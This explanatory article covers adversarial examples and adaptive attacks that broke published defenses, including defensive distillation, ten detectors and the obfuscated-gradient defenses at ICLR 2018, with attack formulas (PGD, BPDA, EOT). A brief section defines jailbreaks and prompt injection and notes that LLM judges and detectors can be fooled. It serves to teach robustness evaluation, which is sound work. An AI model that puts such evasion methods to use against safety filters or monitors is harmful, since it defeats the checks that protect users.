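# Adaptive attacks and the record of published defenses broken after release

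## Background: hostile inputs, threat models and how robustness is measured

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. The standard case is a photograph that a person still recognises but that an image classifier, a program that sorts pictures into categories, now mislabels. Adversarial machine learning, the study of such inputs, also covers malware disguised from a scanner, spam that slips past a filter, and text that leads a chatbot to produce what its developer meant it to refuse. Researchers have proposed many defenses, and others have broken many of them. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) wrote in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that most papers proposing a defense quickly turn out to be incorrect. The vocabulary for judging defenses comes mostly from work on images.

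### The image case

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took photographs that AlexNet, a leading image network of the time, labelled correctly, and searched for the smallest change that would make the network return a different label they chose. In one set of examples, the network labelled every altered photograph "ostrich". The average change over 64 images was 0.0065 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (full brightness), which is less than two of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file.

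Random noise reduces a network's accuracy far less than changes computed to fool it. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Szegedy and colleagues added noise so heavy that a person could hardly read the digits, and a network still classified 51% of them correctly. When they used changes computed against that network, about a sixteenth as large as the noise, it classified none correctly.

Much later research fixes in advance how much the attacker may change and asks how often the attack then succeeds. This limit is the perturbation budget, which papers write as ε (epsilon), and it means something only together with a distance measure. The most common measure is the ℓ∞ ("L-infinity") distance, the largest change to any single number in the input:

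$$\|x' - x\|_\infty = \max_i |x'_i - x_i|$$

Here $x$ is the original image and $x'$ the altered one. Researchers have tested most image defenses on CIFAR-10, a dataset of colour pictures in ten classes, such as cats and trucks. Each picture has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so the classifier receives 3,072 numbers, which the image file stores as whole numbers from 0 to 255. The usual budget is 8/255 (some papers write 0.031), which lets an attacker change every number by up to 8 steps. Other measures suit other attackers. The ℓ2 distance is ordinary straight-line distance and permits a few larger changes, while ℓ0 counts how many numbers differ.

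Eight steps are about 3% of the brightness range. The shifts raise one number and lower its neighbour without forming a shape, so a person usually sees faint grain at most. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) explains simply how such small changes can still have a large effect on a model's output. Suppose the model multiplies each input number by a weight and adds up the results. The attacker raises each number with a positive weight by ε and lowers each number with a negative weight by ε. Every change then pushes the sum in the same direction, for a total of $\epsilon m n$, where $n$ is the number of inputs and $m$ is the average size of a weight. For a CIFAR-10 image at 8/255, that is about $96m$. Random shifts of the same size mostly cancel, and would typically move the sum by about $2m$ if the weights were similar in size.

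Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks, though not linear, are linear enough for their linearity to be the main cause of adversarial examples. That explanation is disputed, but the attacks work whether or not it is right. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found significant non-linear behaviour even within a small distance of an input, and more of it in the direction of the attack than in a random direction.

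Images altered within the attack budget do not always look the same to people. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, ran a small study in which people labelled CIFAR-10 images that an attack had altered, within the 8/255 budget, to fool the researchers' most robust network. They estimated that human accuracy levels off near 90%, because the original label no longer fits roughly one image in ten. Earlier work had found that images made to fool a hardened network are more likely to fool people too, so this matters mostly for the strongest defenses, for which a perfect score is probably not a sensible target.

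### Projected gradient descent

The standard image attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the reference method. Each step computes

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\big(x^t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$$

where $x^t$ is the image after $t$ steps, $y$ the correct label, $\theta$ the model's weights, and $L$ the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives, for each input number, the direction in which a small change raises the loss. The step size is $\alpha$. $S$ is the set of changes that the budget allows, and $\Pi$ is the projection, which moves any number that has left the budget back to its edge.

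If one colour value is 100 in the original image and the budget is 8, the attacker can move it anywhere from 92 to 108. The attack uses a step size of 2 and starts from a random point within the budget, where this value is, say, 105. The attacker computes the gradient and finds that raising the value would increase the loss, so the value goes to 107. The other 3,071 values in the image each move up or down by 2 in the same step. The attacker then computes the gradient again, because it has changed along with the image. If the sign is still positive, the value goes to 109, and the projection pulls it back to 108. The attack repeats this for a set number of steps and succeeds if the model mislabels the final image.

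Mądry and colleagues used 7 such steps during training and 20 in their hardest CIFAR-10 test. An older attack, the fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues, uses the whole budget in a single step. Even this is enough against an ordinary network. When Mądry and colleagues trained one on MNIST without any defense, the one-step attack reduced its accuracy from 99.2% to 6.4% (with a budget of 0.3 on a 0-to-1 scale).

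### What the attacker wants, may do and knows

A threat model is the stated assumptions about the attacker, which Carlini and colleagues divide into goals, capabilities and knowledge. The goal may be any wrong label (an untargeted attack) or one particular wrong label (a targeted attack). For images, the capabilities are usually given as a distance measure and a budget, which is the largest change allowed under that measure. Carlini and colleagues argue that without a threat model, a claim of robustness is either impossible to falsify or trivially false, since an attacker with no limits can swap the image for a different one. They concede that small pixel changes match real threats poorly, but think that a model which cannot withstand even these will almost certainly fail against more realistic attackers.

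Attackers are mainly classed as white-box or black-box, depending on what they know about the model. A white-box attacker sees the model's weights and can compute gradients, as PGD requires. A black-box attacker sees only outputs, which may include the model's scores for each possible answer or only the final answer. Such an attacker can still estimate gradients from many queries, or build an attack on a substitute model and use it on the target, because different networks often fail on the same altered images. Since a white-box attacker can do all of this too, white-box attacks ought to succeed at least as often. When they do worse, the usual reason is gradient masking, meaning that the model's gradients are useless to an attacker although adversarial examples still exist.

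In 1883, Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should stay secure even when the enemy knows its design. In computer security, Kerckhoffs's principle means that defenders should assume the attacker knows how the defense works. Carlini and colleagues adopt it, arguing that nobody can reasonably count on keeping an algorithm secret, even if the weights stay private. A defense that survives a fully informed attacker will also survive a less informed one, but the reverse does not hold.

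The defender may still keep a small secret, like the key to a cipher, if it is easy to replace and an attacker cannot extract it by querying the system. Random numbers that the defense draws afresh for each input meet these conditions. A fixed random vector added to every output does not, because an attacker can subtract the expected output from the observed one to recover the vector. Companies do rely on obscurity, and Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, a paper on the state of the field, grant that layered and partly hidden safeguards have protected users, but object that outsiders cannot then test the safeguards rigorously.

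### Scores, and the attacks behind them

Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a model still classifies correctly when an attacker tries to alter each one to cause an error. It depends on the attack as much as on the model. Mądry and colleagues used adversarial training on a CIFAR-10 network, training it on PGD attacks that they recomputed against the network as it learned. It classified 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly. Its accuracy was 56.1% under the one-step attack, 50.0% under 7 steps of PGD, and 45.8% under 20 steps. The network and the perturbation budget were the same in all three tests, so reporting only the one-step result would have overstated robust accuracy by ten points.

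Average accuracy under each attack can also overstate a model's robustness. If two attacks each fool a model on 30% of images, with no overlap, its accuracy is 70% under either attack alone but 40% against an attacker who tries both on every image. Carlini and colleagues therefore ask researchers to count an input as safe only if every attack they ran on it fails.

Attack success rate is the share of attack attempts, or of attacked cases, in which the attacker achieves its goal. It does not always equal 100% minus robust accuracy, because the two can have different denominators. The network above misclassified 54.2% of images under the strongest PGD attack, but that figure includes images it already misclassified without an attack. Among the images it first classified correctly, the attack succeeded on about 48%.

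The choice of attacks matters most when a defense is new. A static evaluation tests a defense on a fixed set of attacks made without regard to that defense. An adaptive attack is designed after the defense is fully specified, using knowledge of how it works. If a defense adds a detector to flag altered images, a static evaluation would test it on images that fool the classifier alone, and the detector might catch nearly all of them. An adaptive attacker would search for images that fool both. Carlini and colleagues consider evaluations without adaptive attacks "of very limited utility". They regard even a state-of-the-art attack at its default settings as insufficient, because its inventors tuned it against earlier defenses.

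A system's average behaviour can differ from its worst-case behaviour. If a system fails on one input in a billion, a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, but an attacker chooses inputs deliberately.

### Language models

Two kinds of attack on language models correspond to the adversarial image. In a jailbreak, the user writes an input that gets the model to produce what its developer meant it to refuse. In a prompt injection, the user is the victim of an attacker who hides instructions in data that the model reads, such as a web page or an email, to divert it from the user's task. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the two by whom they harm. Jailbreaks mostly concern content that is harmful to the public, while prompt injections harm particular users, for instance when an assistant leaks private files or sends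 an unrequested email.

Attacks are harder to search for in text than in images. A language model reads tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. An attacker can change a pixel's colour value slightly, from 100 to 102, but tokens have no such small changes, so the attacker cannot follow a gradient in small steps. Rando and colleagues describe gradient-guided search over text as extremely inefficient and close to random search, and reported in 2025 that human experts often found the best attacks. With images, a short program finds better attacks than any person.

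Attacks on chatbots also have no natural limit on how much the attacker may change the input. Image attacks need such a limit because the right answer depends on the input. If an attacker replaces a cat with a dog, a classifier that answers "dog" is correct. A developer wants a chatbot to withhold bomb-making instructions however the question is asked, so any input can be a valid attack. Attackers have used role-play, strings of gibberish, very long inputs and conversations over several turns, and some threat models also let them retrain the model. Rando and colleagues argue that forbidden outputs are hard even to define, because an attacker can split a harmful request into harmless-looking questions. This counts against the idea that chatbots are easier to defend because certain outputs should never appear.

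Measuring robustness also requires deciding whether each jailbreak worked. Early papers searched the reply for stock phrases. Most researchers now use a second language model as a "judge", but judges make mistakes. Many count any reply that is not a refusal as a successful attack, even if the reply is useless, and attackers can fool the judge too. A defense that filters outputs with a model similar to the judge can score almost perfectly and still miss whatever the judge misses. Nasr and colleagues therefore checked their successful attacks by hand. Prompt injections are often easier to score, because researchers can check whether the model took a specific action, such as sending an email. For both kinds of attack, success rates should be reported with a measure of the model's usefulness, because a model that refuses every request cannot be jailbroken but is useless.

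### What counts as a break

A defense is broken when its claimed robustness fails under the threat model stated in its paper. If a paper claims robustness to ℓ2 changes of up to 1.5, an attack must stay within that limit to break the defense. Fooling the model with a larger change may reveal something about the defense's practical value, but it doesn't disprove the claim. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) followed this rule when attacking other researchers' defenses, and noted that it is often easy to succeed outside the stated threat model.

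A defense can be broken without its robust accuracy falling to zero. If a paper reports 50% robust accuracy and a better attack within the same budget lowers that to 30%, the published claim is wrong, even though the model may still be harder to fool than an undefended one.

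## Defensive distillation and ten detectors, 2016 to 2017

Defensive distillation is one of the earliest defenses with a well-documented break. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) proposed it in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* as a way to harden a classifier without changing its design or training it on adversarial examples. In their tests on handwritten digits, it cut the success rate of a strong attack of the time from 95.89% to 0.45%. By July 2016, two other researchers had modified that attack so that it succeeded on 96.4% of images.

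### How the defense works

A classifier ends by turning scores into probabilities. The scores are called logits. There is one for each class, and each can be any number. The softmax function converts them:

$$F_i(x) = \frac{e^{z_i(x)/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j(x)/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of class $i$ and $T$ is the temperature, normally 1. A high temperature evens out the probabilities. Papernot and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network gave its top class an average probability of 0.72 at $T = 1$ but only 0.11 at $T = 40$, hardly more than the 0.10 of a uniform guess among ten classes.

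Distillation began as a way to copy a large network into a smaller one by training the small network on the large one's probabilities. Defensive distillation uses two networks of the same size. The defender trains the first at a high temperature and relabels the training images with its probabilities, so a badly written 7 might be labeled "60% seven, 40% one". The defender then trains the second network on these labels at the same temperature, sets the temperature back to 1 and deploys it.

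Papernot and colleagues expected the softer labels to keep the network from fitting its training images too tightly. They also expected smaller gradients, which would make attacks harder. They derived that, for fixed logits, the probabilities respond less to each pixel as the temperature rises, and they assumed this lower sensitivity would remain in the weights when the temperature returned to 1. The gradients did shrink. At $T = 100$, the average gradient was below $10^{-40}$ for 7,908 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 8 images without distillation.

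They tested the defense with their own saliency-map attack, which pushes the most influential pixels to an extreme value until the network returns a label the attacker chose or 112 values have been changed. They made 900 attempts per network, targeting each of the nine wrong labels for 100 images. At $T = 100$ the attack's success rate fell from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10, while accuracy on unaltered images changed by less than 1.4 points. They also estimated that the share of a digit an attacker must change rose from 1.55% to about 14%. But they used the same attack to make this estimate, so it could be no more reliable than the attack.

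The paper said that other attacks might still work and should be tested, but it was more confident about attackers who knew of the defense: "it is not clear how he could exploit this to adapt its attack".

### How the attack recovered

Suppose that for an image of a 7, an ordinary network's logit for "7" exceeds its logit for "1" by 10, and the other classes are too far behind to matter. The softmax gives "7" a probability of about 0.99995. Training at temperature 40 divides the logits by 40 before computing the loss, so the network can reach the same fit by making its logits 40 times larger, which widens the gap to 400. At test time the temperature is 1, so the logits are no longer scaled down, and the probability of "1" is about $e^{-400}$, or roughly $10^{-174}$. The smallest positive number that 32-bit arithmetic can hold is about $10^{-45}$, so the computer stores the probability of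 "1" as exactly 0 and that of "7" as exactly 1.

This stops an attack that follows the gradient of the probabilities. With two classes, the slope of the probability $p$ as the gap changes is $p(1-p)$, which is about 0.00005 for the ordinary network and exactly 0 for the distilled one. Every pixel's gradient contains this factor, so the distilled network's gradient is zero everywhere and the attacker can't use it to decide how to change the image.

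The logit gap of 400 still changes with the pixels, and its gradient is 40 times as large as the ordinary network's and points the same way. Multiplying all the logits by 40 doesn't change which one is largest, so the predicted label stays the same. If distillation did nothing else, the distilled network would mislabel exactly the same altered images as the ordinary one.

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, found that on MNIST the absolute values of the logits added up to 5.8 on average in an ordinary network and 482 in one distilled at $T = 100$. They then divided the logits by $T$ before the softmax, which restored the gradient, and simplified how the saliency-map attack picks pixels. The revised attack produced the label they wanted on 96.4% of images, changing 36 pixels on average. It succeeded on 86% against an ordinary network,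 but they warned that this comparison is not quite fair because they had tuned the attack to the distilled network.

A further weakness of the original saliency-map attack is that it weighs a change in every class's logit equally, even for classes whose probability is practically zero, and larger logits magnify the error. Vanishing gradients cannot explain why the attack fails, because its published form uses the logits. Carlini and Wagner concluded that researchers who see an attack fail should find out why, since the reason may be superficial.

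In the same month, Papernot and McDaniel (2016) reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that the defense also stopped the one-step fast gradient sign method, reducing its success rate on MNIST from 88% to under 1.5% at $T = 100$. This does not conflict with the break, because the fast gradient sign method is another weak attack.

The fuller attack came in August. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, searched for the smallest change $\delta$ that produces a chosen label $t$, by minimising

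$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + c \cdot f(x+\delta), \qquad f(x') = \max\big(\max_{i \neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\; -\kappa\big)$$

where $Z$ stands for the logits. The first term keeps the change small. The second falls until the target's logit is the highest, and $c$ sets the balance between them. The number $\kappa$ sets how far ahead the target must finish, and is normally 0. They had compared seven versions of $f$, and the loss that earlier papers had mostly used, which works on the probabilities, needed the largest changes.

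With this attack and versions of it for the ℓ0 and ℓ∞ distances, Carlini and Wagner succeeded on 100% of images against networks distilled at $T = 100$, on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. For a randomly chosen target label, the average ℓ2 distance on MNIST was 2.2 for distilled networks, compared with 1.76 for ordinary ones. On CIFAR-10 it was 0.60, compared with 0.33. They concluded that distillation adds almost no value. This slightly understates the effect on CIFAR-10, where the distance nearly doubled, but a distance of 0.60 spread evenly over 3,072 colour values still changes each value by less than 3 steps out of 255.

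Carlini and Wagner varied the distillation temperature from 1 to 100. As it rose, the saliency-map attack failed more often, as Papernot and colleagues had found, but the distance that the new attack needed had almost no correlation with temperature (−0.05). Dividing the logits by $T$ did not make the fast gradient sign method effective, and Carlini and Wagner wrote that they could not explain why.

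### Gradient masking

Distillation had masked the gradients without removing the adversarial examples. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), by Papernot, McDaniel and others, gives a simpler example of gradient masking in a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels an image by finding the training images most like it. Its output changes in jumps, so an attacker has no gradient to follow, but slightly altered images can still fool it.

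An attacker can get around the missing gradient by using the gradient of a substitute model. The black-box attack in that paper trained substitutes on each target's outputs for 800 queries. It fooled an Amazon-hosted digit classifier on 96% of altered images and a Google-hosted one on 89%.

The same paper reports clear evidence of masking in a classifier trained on adversarial examples. The classifier was trained with a budget of 0.15, on a 0-to-1 scale, and attacked with a budget of 0.3. Images computed directly on the classifier fooled it 10% of the time, while images computed on a substitute fooled it 39%. The attacker with full access to the classifier did worse than the one without, which is the usual sign of masking. When the training budget was 0.3, the gap nearly vanished (0.9% against 1.3%).

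Carlini and Wagner also broke distillation by transferring adversarial examples from an undefended network. They computed the examples on an ordinary network, setting $\kappa$ high so that it mislabelled them by a wide margin, and then tried them on another network. At a $\kappa$ of about 20, nearly all of them also fooled a second ordinary network. Fooling a distilled network took a $\kappa$ of 40, at which every example succeeded. Carlini and Wagner proposed testing all future defenses this way, because the test doesn't depend on the defended model having usable gradients.

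By May 2017 the defense's inventors agreed that attackers could now evade the original method. In *Extending Defensive Distillation*, Papernot and McDaniel (2017) named gradient masking as one cause and proposed a variant that kept the temperature at 1 and added an "outlier" class for suspicious inputs. They used transferred attacks to check the variant for masking, but they tested it only on MNIST and called the evaluation preliminary. Athalye and colleagues later called masking that follows from how a defense is built "obfuscated gradients".

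### Ten ways to detect an altered image

The outlier class was part of a wider change of approach. Nobody could get classifiers to label adversarial examples correctly, so many researchers tried to detect and reject them instead. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten such methods from seven papers. Nearly all of the methods look for a trace that an attack leaves in the image or the network.

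Three methods use a neural network to detect adversarial examples. Grosse and colleagues retrained the classifier with an extra class for them. Gong and colleagues trained a separate network to tell natural images from adversarial ones, and Metzen and colleagues attached a similar network to the classifier's inner layers.

Other defenses use principal component analysis (PCA), which describes each image as a mixture of patterns, ordered by how much natural images vary along them. Hendrycks and Gimpel noticed that adversarial examples put unusual weight on the last patterns, where natural images hardly vary. Bhagoji and colleagues gave the classifier only the first patterns, which restricts the attacker but does not detect adversarial examples. Li and Li applied PCA to the network's inner layers and passed the results through a chain of simple classifiers, any of which could reject the image.

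Two methods compare distributions. Grosse and colleagues used maximum mean discrepancy, a statistical test, to check whether a batch of images comes from the same source as natural ones. Feinman and colleagues used kernel density estimation to measure how close an image's representation in the last hidden layer lies to those of training images with the same label.

For the remaining two detectors, Feinman and colleagues ran the network repeatedly with random parts switched off (dropout) and flagged images whose predictions varied, while Li and Li blurred each image before classifying it.

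### An attacker who does not know about the detector

Carlini and Wagner tested these methods against three kinds of attacker. The unaware attacker fools the classifier without knowing that a detector exists. The fully informed attacker knows the detector and all its parameters. The partly informed attacker knows what kind of detector it is and how the defender trained it, but doesn't have its parameters or the exact training data.

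The unaware attacker should be easy to catch, and the original papers had mostly tested against attackers of this kind. The difference was the attack. Carlini and Wagner used their 2016 ℓ2 attack in place of older and weaker ones, and several detectors failed at this stage:

- The detector on the inner layers had caught 99% of simple attacks. It now caught 81%, while also flagging 28% of natural images.
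- Li and Li had reported catching 80% of altered images with no false alarms at the first link of their chain. That link now caught 62% on MNIST with 37% false alarms. Because any link can reject an image, the whole chain rejected 92% of natural MNIST images and 98% of natural CIFAR-10 images.
- The batch test could not tell 100 altered MNIST images from natural ones. On CIFAR-10 it failed even with all 10,000 test images.
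- Kernel density worked on MNIST but not on CIFAR-10, where the altered image looked more natural than the original 80% of the time.
- The two networks trained on images caught about 98% on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, for which their inventors had claimed nothing, catching 70% meant flagging 40% of natural images.

The PCA method of Hendrycks and Gimpel also worked on MNIST but found no difference between adversarial and normal images on CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner traced this to MNIST's blank borders, whose pixels are almost always exactly zero. The last principal components consist mostly of these pixels, so the method detected the slight changes that ordinary attacks make to them. An attacker can avoid this by leaving the border unchanged.

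One weakness of these results is that Carlini and Wagner had to rebuild seven of the ten methods, which had no public code. The inner-layer detector was so hard to train that their best version reached only 81%. A better-trained copy might catch more adversarial examples from an attacker unaware of the detector.

### Fooling two models with one search

A fully informed attacker has to find an image that the classifier mislabels and the detector accepts. Searching for each separately doesn't work well, because a change that helps with one can hurt with the other. Carlini and Wagner merged the two models into a single classifier with an additional class, "detected". The merged model, $G$, keeps the classifier's logits $z_1, \dots, z_N$ for the ordinary classes. If $d$ is the detector's score, which is positive when it flags the image, the new class gets the logit

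$$z_{\text{detected}} = (1 + d)\cdot \max_{1 \le j \le N} z_j$$

If the highest classifier logit is 12, for "cat", and the detector score is 0.5, the "detected" class scores 1.5 × 12 = 18 and wins. If the attacker changes the image until "dog" leads with 11 and the detector score is −0.3, the "detected" class scores 0.7 × 11 = 7.7 and "dog" wins. Any image that $G$ labels "dog" has fooled both models, so the attacker can run the ordinary attack on $G$ as if it were one undefended network. The formula also keeps the "detected" score on the same scale as the other logits. If one part of the objective changed by several orders of magnitude during the search, no single value of $c$ would balance it against the size of the change to the image.

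The attack always succeeded against the extra class and the separate network, and it also defeated the inner-layer detector. The table gives the average ℓ2 distance to the adversarial examples. An effective detector would have made this distance much larger.

| Detector | Data | Classifier alone | With detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra class (Grosse and colleagues) | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.26 |
| Separate network (Gong and colleagues) | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.31 |
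| Inner layers (Metzen and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 | 0.169 | 0.227 |
| Kernel density (Feinman and colleagues) | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.81 |
| Dropout (Feinman and colleagues) | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.68 |

The kernel density and dropout detectors each needed its own attack. For kernel density, Carlini and Wagner added a penalty that drops to zero once the image looks more typical than half of the training images. At a distance of 3.81 from the original image, people begin to notice that the digit looks wrong.

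The dropout detector still caught 60% of the altered images when attacked through the merged model, because its uncertainty score comes from probabilities rather than logits, which unbalances the search. Tested only this way, it would have looked like a fairly good defense. Carlini and Wagner then sampled many versions of the network, each with different parts switched off, and looked for one change that fooled all of them. Such a change usually fools the next random version too, and the attack succeeded 98% of the time. On CIFAR-10 the required distance grew about fivefold, to 1.1, a change they still judged invisible. They called dropout the only one of the ten methods they had not completely broken, and randomness the most promising direction for further work.

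Blurring an image by averaging each 3-by-3 patch is the same as adding a layer to the network, and fooling the longer network required no larger change to the image than before. Limiting the classifier to 25 principal components made one simple network nearly three times harder to fool, but an undefended convolutional network, the usual type for images, was even harder to fool.

Hiding the detector's parameters helped little. To test an attacker who knows the defense but not its parameters, Carlini and Wagner split the training data in half and built a copy of the defense on each half. They attacked one copy and tried the resulting images on the other. Against the extra-class defense, 98% of the images also fooled the second copy, the same share as with no defense, and the changes to the images were only 4% larger. Against the inner-layer detector, 84% fooled the second copy, or 98% with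 changes 28% larger. Attackers have since bypassed detectors placed around language models too.

### What Carlini and Wagner advised

Their recommendations were mostly simple, but they noted that most of the papers they had tested followed none of them. They advised researchers to use the strongest known attacks rather than rely on the fast gradient sign method or the saliency-map attack alone. They also wanted researchers to show that an attacker who knows the defense fails, by using a strong attack to minimise a function that is lowest when an image both fools the classifier and passes the detector. Finally, they advised testing on more than MNIST, since kernel density, the best method there, was useless on CIFAR-10.

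Carlini and Wagner also recommended that detector papers report how many altered images they catch and how many natural images they wrongly flag, preferably as the catch rate at 1% false alarms. A detector with 60% accuracy can be useful if it never raises a false alarm, or useless if it rejects most images. Finally, they asked researchers to publish their code, because Carlini and Wagner had often been unable to get it even by writing to the people who developed the defenses.

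## Nine defenses at ICLR 2018 and the discovery of obfuscated gradients

By the end of 2017, researchers commonly tested new defenses with iterative attacks such as PGD, as Carlini and Wagner had advised, and many defenses seemed to pass. One paper accepted for the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference, reported 79% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the strongest attack its researchers knew, up from a previous best of 50%. On 1 February, before the conference opened on 30 April, Athalye and colleagues posted a paper that broke this defense and most of the others in the program, six in all. Their paper won a best paper award at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July.

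### Close to a census

Researchers who break defenses usually choose their own targets, so their results don't give a general failure rate. Athalye and colleagues instead examined every accepted ICLR 2018 paper that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof, which excluded two papers with proofs and one that claimed robustness only against black-box attackers. An early version of the study covered eight papers, and the final version added a ninth. The set is therefore close to a complete list of the defenses one conference accepted in one year, but it doesn't include rejected papers or papers from other conferences.

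Including Ma and colleagues' method for recognising adversarial examples is debatable, because they told Athalye's team that they did not intend it as a defense. The team tested it anyway because readers might be tempted to use it as one.

The attacker in the study knew the defense and the network's weights but could not predict the random numbers that a defense drew when it classified an image. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the attacker could cause any wrong label. ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, has many near-identical classes, so the attacker had to produce a specific wrong label chosen at random, which is harder. The ImageNet test used 1,000 images.

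Only four of the teams had released complete source code, and Athalye's team built its own copies of the defenses. A faulty copy would be easy to break. Carlini (2018) addressed this concern in his conference slides. Athalye's team had first reproduced each original claim against the original, weaker attack, then shown its results to the defenses' inventors and published all its code.

Seven of the nine defenses relied on obfuscated gradients, a form of gradient masking caused by a defense's own design. Athalye and colleagues identified three ways that defenses cause this masking and developed an attack for each.

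### Shattered gradients and BPDA

A shattered gradient is missing or wrong, usually because the defense contains a step that cannot be differentiated. Rounding is the simplest case, since its output stays constant and then jumps as the input changes.

Guo and colleagues, for example, altered each image before classifying it. They tried five alterations: cropping and rescaling at random, reducing the number of brightness levels, JPEG compression, deleting random pixels and filling the gaps smoothly, and rebuilding the image from small patches of clean photographs. The best kept accuracy above 60% under the strongest attack the group tried.

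Such a defense has the form $f(g(x))$, where $g$ cleans the image and $f$ is an ordinary classifier. The attacker cannot differentiate $g$. But $g$ must leave ordinary images nearly as they were, or the classifier would stop recognising them, so $g(x) \approx x$. A function that returns its input has a slope of 1. Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) uses this slope in place of the missing one:

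$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\big|_{x=\hat{x}} \approx \nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x=g(\hat{x})}$$

The attacker runs the real defense on the current image $\hat{x}$, computes the classifier's gradient at the cleaned image $g(\hat{x})$, and applies that gradient to $\hat{x}$.

Suppose an image is a single pixel with the value 0.52. The defense rounds the pixel to the nearest 0.1, and the classifier then answers "cat" if the result is below 0.55 and "dog" if it is above. The attacker can change the pixel by up to 0.06, so it can reach anything from 0.46 to 0.58. The defense rounds 0.52 to 0.5, so the answer is "cat". Both 0.51 and 0.53 also round to 0.5, so the true gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow.

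With BPDA, the attacker computes the gradient as if the rounding passed its input through unchanged. At 0.5, the classifier's score for "dog" rises with the pixel value, so the attacker raises the pixel by 0.02, to 0.54. This still rounds to 0.5, so the gradient still points up. The next step reaches 0.56, which rounds to 0.6, and the answer changes to "dog". The total change is 0.04, well inside the budget. Without the defense, the answer would have changed at 0.55, so the rounding had hidden the adversarial example without removing it.

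The substitution must apply only to the backward pass, the part of the computation that produces gradients. An attacker who also skipped the rounding on the forward pass would count changing an image value from 0.52 to 0.54 as progress, although the defense undoes that change. When Athalye and colleagues tried replacing the defense on both passes, the attack did not work at all against one of the nine defenses and was many times less effective against another.

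Researchers already trained networks that contain rounding by treating the rounding step as the identity on the backward pass, a method called the "straight-through estimator." *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a textbook by Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023), illustrates it with JPEG compression, where the attack's backward function returns the gradient it receives. BPDA is more general. If a layer $f^i$ in the middle of a network cannot be differentiated, the attacker finds any smooth function that behaves similarly and uses its slope on the backward pass.

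BPDA defeated four of Guo and colleagues' five alterations, and the method for random defenses described below defeated the fifth, random cropping, with accuracy falling to 0%. The size of the change made to the images is less certain, because the summary of results gives it as 0.005 and the final text as 0.05, on a scale where 1 is full brightness. The larger figure is an average of about 13 steps out of 255 per colour value, more than the usual 8.

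### A detector that the attacker could ignore

Ma and colleagues' method also had a shattered gradient, but it needed no BPDA. It computes a quantity called local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) from the distances between an image and its nearest neighbours in a batch of ordinary images:

$$\mathrm{LID}(x) = \frac{k}{\sum_{i=1}^{k}\log\big(r_k(x)/r_i(x)\big)}$$

$r_i(x)$ is the distance to the $i$-th nearest neighbour. LID is about 2.9 for two neighbours at distances 1 and 2, and about 19 for neighbours at 1.8 and 2, because nearly equal distances make the logarithms close to zero. Ma and colleagues measured the distances in the network's inner layers, found that adversarial examples had higher LID values than ordinary images, and trained a simple classifier to tell them apart.

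"Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality" reports an adaptive attack that added a penalty for high local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) to the usual search. It succeeded 0% of the time, even with no limit on how far the image could change. As an image moves, its nearest neighbours change, so a gradient that pulls it toward its current neighbours soon points the wrong way.

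Athalye and colleagues left LID out of the search and made images that the classifier mislabelled by a wide margin, as Carlini and Wagner had done when they transferred attacks to distilled networks. With a budget of 0.015, this cut the classifier's accuracy to 2%. The detector accepted 97% of the altered images as normal, compared with 98% of unaltered ones. The high LID values that Ma and colleagues had measured may therefore be specific to particular attacks rather than common to adversarial examples in general.

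### Stochastic gradients and EOT

Some defenses randomly change the image or the network each time they classify. The attacker cannot know the random numbers, so a gradient computed from one draw may be wrong for the next.

Expectation over transformation (EOT) finds a change that works on average. If the defense applies a random transformation $t$, drawn from a distribution $T$, the gradient of the average output equals the average of the gradients:

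$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\, f(t(x)) = \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\, \nabla_x f(t(x)) \approx \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\nabla_x f(t_j(x))$$

At each step the attacker draws $k$ transformations, computes a gradient for each and follows the average. Suppose one pixel's gradient is +1 in seven draws out of ten and −1 in the other three. An attack using a single draw moves the pixel the wrong way 30% of the time, but the average over all ten is +0.4, which points the right way. Carlini and Wagner had used the same idea in 2017 against the dropout detector. Athalye had developed EOT that year to make physical objects that fool a classifier from many angles.

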